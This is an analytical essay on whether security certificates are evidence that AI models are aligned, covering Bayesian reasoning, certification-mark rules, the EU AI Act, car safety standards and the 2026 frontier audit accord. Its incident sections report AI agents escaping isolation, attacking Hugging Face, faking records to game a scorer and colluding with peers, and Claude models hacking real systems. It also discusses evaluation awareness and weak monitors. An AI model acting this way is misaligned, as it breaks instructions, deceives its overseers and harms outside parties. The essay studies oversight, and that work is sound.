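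Anthropic's question about whether its models are FedRAMP authorized is slightly better evidence, since companies usually publish answers to questions that customers ask. But those customers may only have wanted to know which product they were allowed to buy. FedScoop wrote that a FedRAMP High authorization typically shows that a tool is "ripe for the federal government's most sensitive workloads". That claim is broader than a finding about security controls, but it is a reporter's summary, and an agency would still have to decide whether to use Grok.

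The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the mistake is rare. Companies seldom publish the reasoning behind their purchases, and researchers have not asked the people who approve AI products what they think ISO/IEC 42001 covers. Evidence about SAS 70 came from both suppliers and buyers, but almost all the evidence about AI certificates comes from suppliers.

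## Can a security certificate be evidence that a model is aligned?

A security certificate could give a buyer reason to trust a company's models a little more, though the buyer would be wrong to read it as a finding about alignment. A certificate can be evidence about something the auditor never examined if the companies that hold it differ in that respect from those that don't.

### When a certificate counts as evidence

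Edelman's test for privacy seals works for any certificate and any property. A certificate is evidence of a property only if companies that have the property are more likely to hold the certificate than companies that lack it. Bayes' rule gives how much the certificate raises the probability that a company has the property.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a company's model is aligned. Out of 1,000 such companies, 700 would have aligned models and 300 would have misaligned ones. If 90 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second hold a security certificate, then 630 companies with aligned models and 240 with misaligned models are certified. The chance that a certified company's model is aligned is therefore 630 ÷ 870, or about 72 percent, compared with 70 percent before the buyer knew about the certificate.

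If *a* is the share of companies with aligned models that hold the certificate, and *b* the share of companies with misaligned models that do, the general formula is

P(aligned | certificate) = 0.7*a* ÷ (0.7*a* + 0.3*b*).

| Certified, if the model is aligned (*a*) | Certified, if it is misaligned (*b*) | Chance of alignment with a certificate | Chance of alignment without one |
|---|---|---|---|
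| 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 54% |
| 60% | 80% | 64% | 82% |

With equal rates, the buyer learns nothing. In the bottom row, as with TRUSTe's seal, holding the certificate is a slightly bad sign.

Even in the middle row, the hopeful case, the certificate raises the buyer's confidence that the model is aligned by only two percentage points. To raise it from 70 to 95 percent, the buyer would need a certificate that companies with aligned models are about eight times as likely to hold, such as one held by 90 percent of them and 11 percent of the others.

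Additional certificates are weaker evidence of alignment than they seem. Suppose a buyer is 70 percent confident that a model is aligned, then sees six certificates, each held by 90 percent of companies with aligned models and 80 percent of companies with misaligned ones. If the buyer treated the certificates as independent, that confidence would rise to 83 percent. But if a company that has one nearly always gets the other five, because they involve the same controls and staff, the buyer's confidence should stay close to 72 percent, the level one certificate supports.

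A certificate that every leading company holds can't be used to rank those companies. Nearly all the large US AI developers have a SOC 2 report, so it does little to rank them. It may still distinguish them from a startup that has none.

All these rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones yet. Edelman could count bad websites among half a million, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and there is no reliable way to sort their models into aligned and misaligned. People can only argue about whether *a* is larger than *b*, and by how much.

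### The case for relevance

The simplest argument for treating a security certificate as evidence of alignment is that a company careful about security may also be careful about alignment. A company that reviews access to its systems every quarter, records its failures and fixes them may also investigate a strange test result from a model instead of explaining it away. US workplaces that sought a safety certificate similarly already had fewer injuries than others, although that certificate was about safety, the same subject as the injuries, while a security certificate is not about alignment.

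Good records help with both security and alignment. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. While assembling material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found no other cases as serious.

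A company that had kept poor logs could not have made that search. A security auditor who checks that a company's logs are complete and protected from tampering is therefore checking something an alignment researcher will need later. But the auditor does not read the logs for signs of misbehavior, and a company could keep perfect logs without anyone reading them.

Another argument is that the developer's tests no longer describe the model in use if someone has stolen or altered its weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to drop its limits. An intruder or a dishonest employee who alters them could give the model a hidden goal after testing has finished. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's own models, separately claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment"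 is low, and weak security would undermine that claim.

In this argument, security is a precondition for trusting evidence about alignment, but is not itself such evidence. Knowing that nobody has tampered with a model is useful to someone who has good reason to think it was originally aligned. Poor security should therefore lower a buyer's confidence more than good security raises it, much as in the middle row of the table, where a missing certificate subtracts 16 points and a present one adds two.

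The certificate also has to cover the right computers. A certificate for a commercial chat service may not cover the machines the company uses to train its next model.

### The case against

Most security controls target people and outside software, while alignment concerns what the model tries to do with the access its developer gives it. A model learns its aims in training, and an auditor could confirm that every entry point to the training cluster was secure and still learn nothing about those aims.

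Evaluators who study misbehavior ask different questions from a security auditor. In a June progress report, METR (2026) treats AI agents' capabilities, alignment and monitoring as separate subjects. On alignment, METR asks whether agents would attempt harmful actions, and it charts incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended. Whether the agent acted knowingly matters because an agent that deletes the wrong folder by accident may leave the same gap in a backup as one that deletes it to hide a mistake, but only the second has an alignment problem.

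Companies also seek security certificates because large customers require them, which has little to do with how careful the companies are. If the companies in the biggest hurry to sell also get certified fastest, *a* could even be smaller than *b*. There is no evidence that this happens among AI developers, but buyers who assume the opposite also lack evidence.

The division between security and alignment is less clear than it was, because AI agents now work inside companies' systems with their own accounts and permissions. A rule that limits what an employee can access can also limit an agent. Such controls contain a model by restricting what it can do, regardless of what it is trying to do. They can prevent harm from a misaligned model, but they do not change its aims.

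### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved both containment and motives. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

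*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two of the investigators work at METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could redact non-public information.

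The findings separate fairly well into those about containment and those about motives, meaning the reasons the agents gave in their written reasoning.

| Event | Containment | Motives |
|---|---|---|
| Agents set up a message board | A shared store of software packages let supposedly isolated agents leave messages for each other | Many had concluded that their task was impossible and wanted help cheating |
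| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Agents reached the open internet and found working login credentials exposed there | They hoped to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and knew that the attack was out of bounds |
| Agents falsified parts of their own records | About 7 percent of the transcripts contain faked actions, all of them apparently small trials | They wanted to deceive the scorer, and the investigators saw no case where the stated target was a human |

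OpenAI had some warning that the isolation was weak. On June 26 agents gained administrator access to the package store, which they were already using to exchange messages. An outage on July 4 led to a security investigation. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store on July 6, which erased the old messages, and allowed experiments to restart on July 7. By July 8 agents were leaving messages in the store again.

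Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes, so they had no need to steal the answers. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw, so they spent days trying to fool it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, and that the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the codes.

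More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Their reasoning showed they recognized the attack as out of bounds and unethical. They took part because they thought the board's research on cheating would be useful, and because they tended to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but might help the rest.

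The test partly explains the behavior. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its programs cannot be broken in the required way, which gave many agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. A researcher also told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. The behavior was still not aligned, because the agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw and knew they were breaking them. But a hidden long-term plan isn't needed to explain it. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behavior arose in training.

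These findings are less certain than they would be for a simpler case because Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5 percent of the agents involved in the case had also run. They caught the reviewing agents making mistakes and siding with the agents under review, and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

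### What the incident means for the two arguments

One incident at one company cannot establish a correlation between care in one area and care in another, though this incident is consistent with one. The company had both weak isolation and agents that knowingly broke their instructions. A more careful team might have removed the impossible tasks and also closed the package store to messages. But removing those tasks would have taken away the agents' reason to cheat without changing how they behave when they have one.

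The argument against inferring alignment from security is stronger. If the isolation had worked perfectly, each agent with an impossible task would have worked on it alone and Hugging Face would have been safe, but the agents would have been just as willing to cheat. OpenAI might also have learned much less about that willingness. Good containment can make a misaligned model look better than it is, because the model has fewer chances to misbehave where anyone would notice.

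It is not clear whether any certificate covered the test environment. OpenAI's security certificates are for customer products, but about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were running a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Its latest SOC 2 report also covers a period that ended before the attack began, and the stated scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may or may not include internal experiments.

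Wijk and colleagues did not examine certificates, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the scope of their work. The attack therefore does not show that an auditor missed something. An auditor responsible for checking the package store might have asked whether OpenAI had fixed the weakness that agents exploited in June, and a good answer would have been reassuring about containment.

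### Incidents with and without a security failure

Two sets of incidents at Anthropic allow a rough comparison, because one of them began with a security failure and the other did not.

All four break-ins that Anthropic found in its transcripts happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, leaving it connected to the internet. A model that attacks a computer it believes is part of an exercise may only be doing what it was asked, so its motives are harder to judge than those of the OpenAI agents, which knew Hugging Face was off limits.

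The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. No barrier had failed, so no audit of the barriers could have predicted this. Only studying the model's behavior could show what it would do with an open connection. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard, which will prevent some harm in future tests but doesn't explain why the model behaved that way.

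Anthropic has given different explanations for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. In a letter to the US Congress, it said they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the phrase from a list of complaints by the safety advocate Nathan Calvin and notes that the company later walked the letter back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

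In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This is a better account because the misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there.

Someone who concludes from a clean security report that a model is aligned assumes that good security leaves nothing else to worry about. The letter made a closely related mistake in treating a security fault as proof that the model was not misaligned, which assumes that a failure can't have both causes.

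### What direct evidence of alignment looks like

To argue that its models are aligned, a company needs evidence about the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on August 14, is one of the fullest attempts to provide it. It covers the period up to July 15 and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The rating in February was very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

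Anthropic builds the argument from eight claims, which come down to these steps:

1. The models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that runs through all of a model's behavior, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is possible, but the expected harm is low.
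5. If a model is misaligned after all, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

The two remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that nobody has deliberately engineered a misaligned model. The security of the model weights has its own heading only in an appendix on monitoring, next to sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment). Weight security supports the part of the argument about limiting damage, but not the claims about the models' goals.

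Anthropic has four lines of evidence for its claim about pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of the finished models. It says that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining lines of evidence strengthens a case in this way only if they would not all fail for the same reason, which is also why six overlapping certificates provide little more evidence than one.

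Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested, could cause such a shared failure. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness may have weakened the alignment assessment. Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among its limitations.

Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of being aligned, and an aligned model passes an alignment test 95 percent of the time. If a misaligned model passes 30 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is aligned to 88 percent. If a misaligned model can recognize the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 71 percent. An alignment test can then be weaker evidence of alignment than the security certificate in the earlier example.

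Cotra (2026), who was also one of the investigators at OpenAI, makes a similar complaint about the whole field in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

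### METR's review of the argument

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They assessed the company's argument and evidence but did not test the models again for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

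The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and to its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

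Evaluators can argue that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, even though evidence about alignment cannot yet support that conclusion. A misaligned model must be both willing and able to cause a catastrophe. If it cannot carry out a long and complicated plan without being caught, its willingness matters much less. Ability is easier to study than willingness because evaluators can give a model difficult tasks and see where it fails. A model could fail on purpose, but it would have to do so consistently across many tasks while evaluators looked for signs of it.

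Reassurance that a model would probably fail if it attempted something catastrophic weakens as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model would make such an attempt and a 1 percent chance that it would succeed if it tried. The overall risk is 0.2 percent. If a later model has the same aims but would succeed half the time, the risk is 10 percent.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but Jurkovic and colleagues came close to saying that the evidence was not good enough to tell whether Claude is aligned. Someone who hears only about the agreement could easily mistake it for an outside finding that Claude is aligned. The agreement also applies to the models Anthropic had by mid-July.

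METR had much more access for its next review, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

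## Which rules have kept certificates to their subject?

METR's reviewers could only use careful wording to limit what people inferred from their agreement with Anthropic. Certifiers, lawmakers and car engineers have written rules to keep a finding about one subject from counting as evidence about another. Some restrict where a company may display a certificate, some limit its legal effect, and some set separate standards for different causes of harm.

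### Keeping marks off products

Certifiers give their clients a logo, called a certification mark, to use in advertising. A dairy with an ISO 9001 certificate might want to print the mark on its milk bottles, where shoppers could easily take it to mean that someone had tested the milk.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for certifiers of management systems, rules out using a management system certificate to suggest that a product is certified. *CB Registration Marks*, a forum post by Vianna, quotes an older edition, under which a company could not use the certification mark on a product, on packaging "seen by the consumer", or in any other way that might suggest "product conformity". Laboratory reports counted as products, so a certified laboratory could not put the mark on its test results.

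The 2015 edition also has a rule about written statements. European Accreditation, the association of the bodies that assess Europe's certifiers, applied the rule to milk bottles in *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017). It agreed that a company cannot put the mark on the bottle but can put a statement there, because a bottle is packaging. The statement must refer to the management system, not the milk. Packaging means anything a person can remove without damaging the product, so an identification plate fixed to a machine counts as part of the machine.

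Certifiers turn these rules into instructions for their clients. BM TRADA (2024) allows its mark on shipping boxes, which consumers rarely see, if the client adds a statement that the product comes from a plant whose management system meets the named standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *BIS Mark and Accreditation Mark* (2020) has a similar rule for boxes. It bans the mark on products, even with a statement, but allows it in advertising pamphlets. Citation ISO Certification's *CIC Certification Representation Policy* (2023) also forbids clients to use ISO's logo or imply that ISO has endorsed them.

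The certifier NQA gives American and British clients different instructions about putting its marks on packaging. American clients may do so if it is clear that only the management system is certified, but NQA (2023) lists product packaging among the places where British clients should not use the marks.

These documents show what certifiers require, not how often companies comply. A certifier can act against misuse, though the offender is also its paying customer. For product certificates, Open Textbooks for Hong Kong lists corrective action, legal action and publicizing the offense.

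The rule is also harder to apply to software than to milk, because software often has no packaging. Bureau Veritas, whose guidance covers ISO/IEC 27001 as well as ISO 9001, allows the mark on a web page that shows a product from a certified site, but may require an explanatory statement beside it. A company can also mislead readers in a press release without using the mark. The older edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 required certifiers to stop clients from making misleading statements about their certification. Such a clause could be tested on IBM's claim that its management-system certification "applies to IBM Granite language models".

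Even an accurate statement may not prevent a halo effect like the one Houston and Taylor's results suggest. A shopper might think better of the milk after reading that the dairy has a certified management system, even though that statement is not about the milk.

### Limiting a certificate's legal effect

Under Article 42(2) of the EU's AI Act, a company with a high-risk AI system can use a cybersecurity certificate to meet only the Act's cybersecurity requirement. Article 15 requires such systems to be accurate, robust and secure. If the company has a suitable certificate, regulators presume that the system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only "in so far as" the certificate "or parts thereof cover those requirements" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 42*).

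According to the Act's introduction, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the presumption does not affect the requirements on accuracy and robustness. The certificate must also come from a scheme under the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, and the scheme's reference must be published in the Official Journal. A SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would not be enough to create the presumption.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the AI Act. The company has an EU cybersecurity certificate that covers access controls and encryption but not data poisoning. The Joint Research Centre names data poisoning among the threats that standards must address to cover Article 15 fully. The company would still have to prove that its software meets many requirements the certificate doesn't cover.

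| Requirement | What the company would still have to show |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | It has identified the risks to applicants and tested its safeguards |
| Data (Article 10) | Its training data is suitable, and it has dealt with unwanted bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | It has documented the system |
| Record keeping (Article 12) | The software logs what someone would need to trace a problem |
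| Transparency (Article 13) | Employers can understand the rankings and know the software's limits |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A recruiter can overrule a ranking |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | The software meets suitable accuracy thresholds |
| Robustness (Article 15) | The software copes with errors and faults, such as a garbled résumé |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | The software resists data poisoning and other attacks that the certificate does not cover |
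| Quality management (Article 17) | It has a system for complying with the Act |

The certificate settles only part of the cybersecurity requirement. Article 42(1) might give the company some help with the data requirement, because it creates a separate presumption of compliance for systems trained and tested on data that reflects the setting where people will use them. That presumption applies only to the relevant requirements in Article 10(4).

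The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, provides another route. Under its Article 12, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, a high-risk AI system that falls within both laws counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own security requirements, such as having no known exploitable vulnerabilities and preventing unauthorized access.
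2. The manufacturer finds and fixes vulnerabilities in the way the law requires, for instance by supplying security updates.
3. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

The last condition has much the same effect as "in so far as" in Article 42(2). If the hiring-software company had no protection against data poisoning, it would struggle to write an honest declaration. This route again excludes accuracy and robustness. In July 2026 lawmakers added it to the AI Act as Article 42(3). They explained in the amending law, also on EUR-Lex, that they wanted to make the link between the two laws more visible without changing it.

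It is too early to know how well these limits work. The same amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety laws. The Cyber Resilience Act's main obligations start on December 11, 2027, although its reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

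Article 42(2) also sets out what regulators should presume, but an employer who sees the cybersecurity certificate on a sales page can still assume that the rankings are fair. Even when the scope is narrow, the evidence need not be independent. Article 42(2) accepts a "statement of conformity" as well as a certificate, and the manufacturer itself issues the declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act.

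### Separate standards for separate causes of harm

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking does not brake for a van stopped in its lane. A broken circuit may have kept the signal from reaching the brakes, or every part may have worked as designed but the camera system could not make out a white van against a low sun.

The car industry has a different standard for each of these causes. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", where a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation.

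The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and addresses faults that make the vehicle depart from it. A car can therefore pass under ISO 26262 and still hit a stopped van. Suppose the designers require the system to detect 99.9 percent of stopped vehicles, and it does. In a million approaches to stopped vehicles, it will miss about 1,000 without any malfunction. An engineer working under ISO 26262 could confirm that the system performs as specified, but someone still has to ask whether 99.9 percent is enough and whether most of the misses happen in low sun.

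ISO 21448 deals with those questions. It covers two kinds of weakness, which *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) illustrates with braking. The specification can be inadequate, for example if it has the car brake too gently in a certain situation, or performance can be inadequate, for example if an object detector misses too many obstacles. Either weakness causes dangerous behavior only under particular circumstances, called triggering conditions, such as the low sun in the example.

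Engineers following ISO 21448 look for such conditions and judge whether the car's response is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the system or restrict when it can operate, then test it in known and unfamiliar scenarios. They also need to decide how much risk is acceptable, and might base this on how often accidents happen in ordinary traffic.

ISO 21448 includes a table that assigns causes of harm to standards. The failure to brake for the van could come under any of these:

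| Why the car did not brake | Where the cause belongs |
|---|---|
| A circuit failed | ISO 26262 |
| The detector missed the van in low sun | ISO 21448 |
| The driver wrongly thought the braking system was on | ISO 21448 and European principles on the design of controls and displays |
| An attacker used a security flaw to disable the system | ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard |

Someone who knows only that a car meets ISO 26262 can use this table to see which causes that standard does not cover and where to look for evidence about them. ISO also lists what ISO 21448 excludes, including cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. Few certificates that companies advertise come with such a clear guide to what they do not cover.

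*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for part of an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developers followed a draft of ISO 21448 and stated that they would not discuss security because the draft excluded deliberate attacks, so readers have no reason to think the safety case covers hacking.

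The two car standards partly overlap. ISO concedes that one could call an inadequate design a kind of systematic fault, which would bring it under ISO 26262. *STEAM & MoSAFE* places weaknesses in components under both standards, but describes ISO 26262 as insufficient for components that use AI. Two teams could disagree about who should handle a faulty detector, and each might leave it to the other.

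Separate standards can also leave gaps. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a car that is "perfectly functionally safe" under ISO 26262 can still cause accidents if its behavioral logic is wrong. It adds that the 2019 version of ISO 21448 was written for driver-assistance systems and probably not sufficient for more automated cars. ISO extended the standard to all levels of automation in the 2022 edition.

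*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that even a broader definition of safety is inadequate if it applies only under specified conditions, such as dry roads in daylight. Without a human driver, the car itself must avoid driving outside those conditions. ISO plans to revise the 2022 edition (ISO, 2022).

The car standards are good evidence that engineers can separate causes of harm and explain the boundaries to one another, but not that the separation has reduced crashes or that car buyers understand it. To measure the effect on crashes, researchers would have to compare similar cars developed with and without ISO 21448 and account for the improvements carmakers were making to cameras and software over the same years.

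### Does separation cost too much?

The main objection to separate certificates is that companies would pay for more audits and the public would see more labels. Both concerns are reasonable. EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements partly because late standards and guidance threatened to raise companies' costs significantly. When de Almeida and colleagues tested AI labels, a label listing seven principles raised trust more than a plain one, so extra labels could make overconfidence worse.

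Separate findings do not always require separate audits. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor needs 40 days to learn how a company works and 20 more to examine each of three properties. Three separate audits would take 180 days, while a combined audit would take 100 because the auditor would have to learn how the company works only once.

| Arrangement | Days of work |
|---|---|
| One audit of one property | 60 |
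| Three unconnected audits | 180 |
| One combined audit with three findings | 100 |

The combined audit takes 40 more days than examining a single property, and those days provide evidence about the other two. A company can avoid the extra days only by leaving those properties unexamined. Combining audits would save less time if each property needed specialists who had to learn about the company for themselves.

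EU lawmakers have tried to reduce duplication in a similar way. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act places the cybersecurity assessment of most high-risk AI systems within the AI Act's procedure. A certifier competent under the AI Act can also check the cybersecurity requirements, provided that authorities have assessed its competence to do so. The manufacturer can combine its declarations under different laws in a single file, but each remains a separate document.

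The EU also limits the number of labels. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the CE mark is supposed to be the only mark guaranteeing that a product meets the law's requirements. Shoppers see fewer marks as a result, but they cannot tell from the CE mark what anyone examined. PIP's breast implants also carried a CE mark. The rule that keeps management-system marks off products would not have removed it, because it was legally required.

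A better answer to the worry about labels is to keep the findings separate in the documents that regulators and professional buyers use, and to show the public fewer marks. Google removed the browser padlock without weakening the encryption behind it. Splitting SAS 70 into SOC 1 and SOC 2 added report names, but it gave buyers a security report to ask for. A purchasing form with a separate line for each property would take a little longer to fill in than one with a single "certified" box, but an empty line would show the buyer which property nobody had examined.

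## How could frontier AI audits keep security and alignment findings apart?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The agreement leaves most of the auditors' scope open, so the companies can still choose whether auditors report security and alignment findings separately or give a single verdict.

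### What the auditors will examine

The promise to hire auditors comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of the six companies signed on September 29 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as deliberately light-touch.

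The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models in training and in use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
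2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and oversees the fixes.

The external auditor therefore examines the company's controls. Suppose a company designs its monitoring to catch 80 percent of a model's attempts to access systems without permission. In one month the model makes 50 attempts, the monitoring catches 40, and staff deal with all 40 within a day. The auditor could truthfully report that the controls operated as intended, even though the model tried to break in 50 times.

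The word "cybersecurity" in the first layer is also easy to misread. It is listed with biological and chemical threats, so it seems to mean the danger that a model will carry out cyberattacks or help people who do. None of the four layers mentions protecting the company's own model weights from theft. An auditor could finish the work without examining the kind of information security a SOC 2 report covers, but a customer who heard about a "cybersecurity" audit could easily assume it had been examined.

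### What the December deadlines added

On December 3 the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on dates for five commitments, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on its compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors' work.

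A company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. This could be useful if the auditor warns the company that a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that writes the standard would later be judging its own work.

The White House also described the controls more narrowly than the accord does. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies will monitor alignment "around critical areas" so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A model could plant errors in code it has permission to edit without accessing anything unexpected, so an auditor could report favorably on such "alignment" controls without looking for sabotage or deception. The full definition of "critical areas" is still unsettled, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*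 (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the news site Semafor.

| Part of the scope | What the companies have agreed | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Thing | Controls, monitoring and detection for frontier models | Which models, and whether agents that work only inside the company count |
| Property | Whether the controls operate as intended | Whether controls that work as intended are good enough |
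| Criteria | Minimum internal standards, due January 31 | What the standards require |
| Period | – | Which months the auditor examines, and when the report is due |
| Method | – | Whether the auditor reads records, tests models, or both |
| Level of assurance | – | How confident the auditor must be |
| Intended reader | The board committee | Whether customers and the public will see anything |

The companies also have not settled who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigor. One might hire accountants to check whether staff reviewed each alert, and another might hire AI researchers to try to evade the monitoring. Desai heads the firm that examined CDCK and certified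 Anthropic, and stricter rules could bring it business, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. Desai also warns that if major risks fall outside an evaluator's scope, customers "might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement".

### Did the press describe the audits accurately?

Mascellino accurately reports that the outside auditor will assess whether the company's controls are working. But *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), another Reuters story, whose reporters had a copy of the agreement, says the auditors will assess "whether AI systems are working as their designers intended". That is close to the definition of alignment, and a much larger task than the one in the accord.

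The White House said in December that each company would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". "To monitor model safety" could describe the auditor's job, the internal team's, or both. The headline of Stan's article applies it to the auditors, while the article's list of commitments applies it only to the internal team. Semafor's opening sentence, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reproduces, uses the phrase "external safety auditors".

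Only the Straits Times story is plainly wrong, and nobody has asked its readers what they concluded. But the broad reading appeared on the day of the signing, before any company had an audit to advertise.

### A proposal for auditing the whole company

Eight months before the accord, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out in detail how such audits could work. Independent experts would verify what frontier developers claim about safety and security, and judge the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would see non-public information such as training processes, governance records and the inner workings of models. Some contributors work at METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and other organizations that could gain work from the proposal, and not all contributors endorse every part of it.

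Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk:
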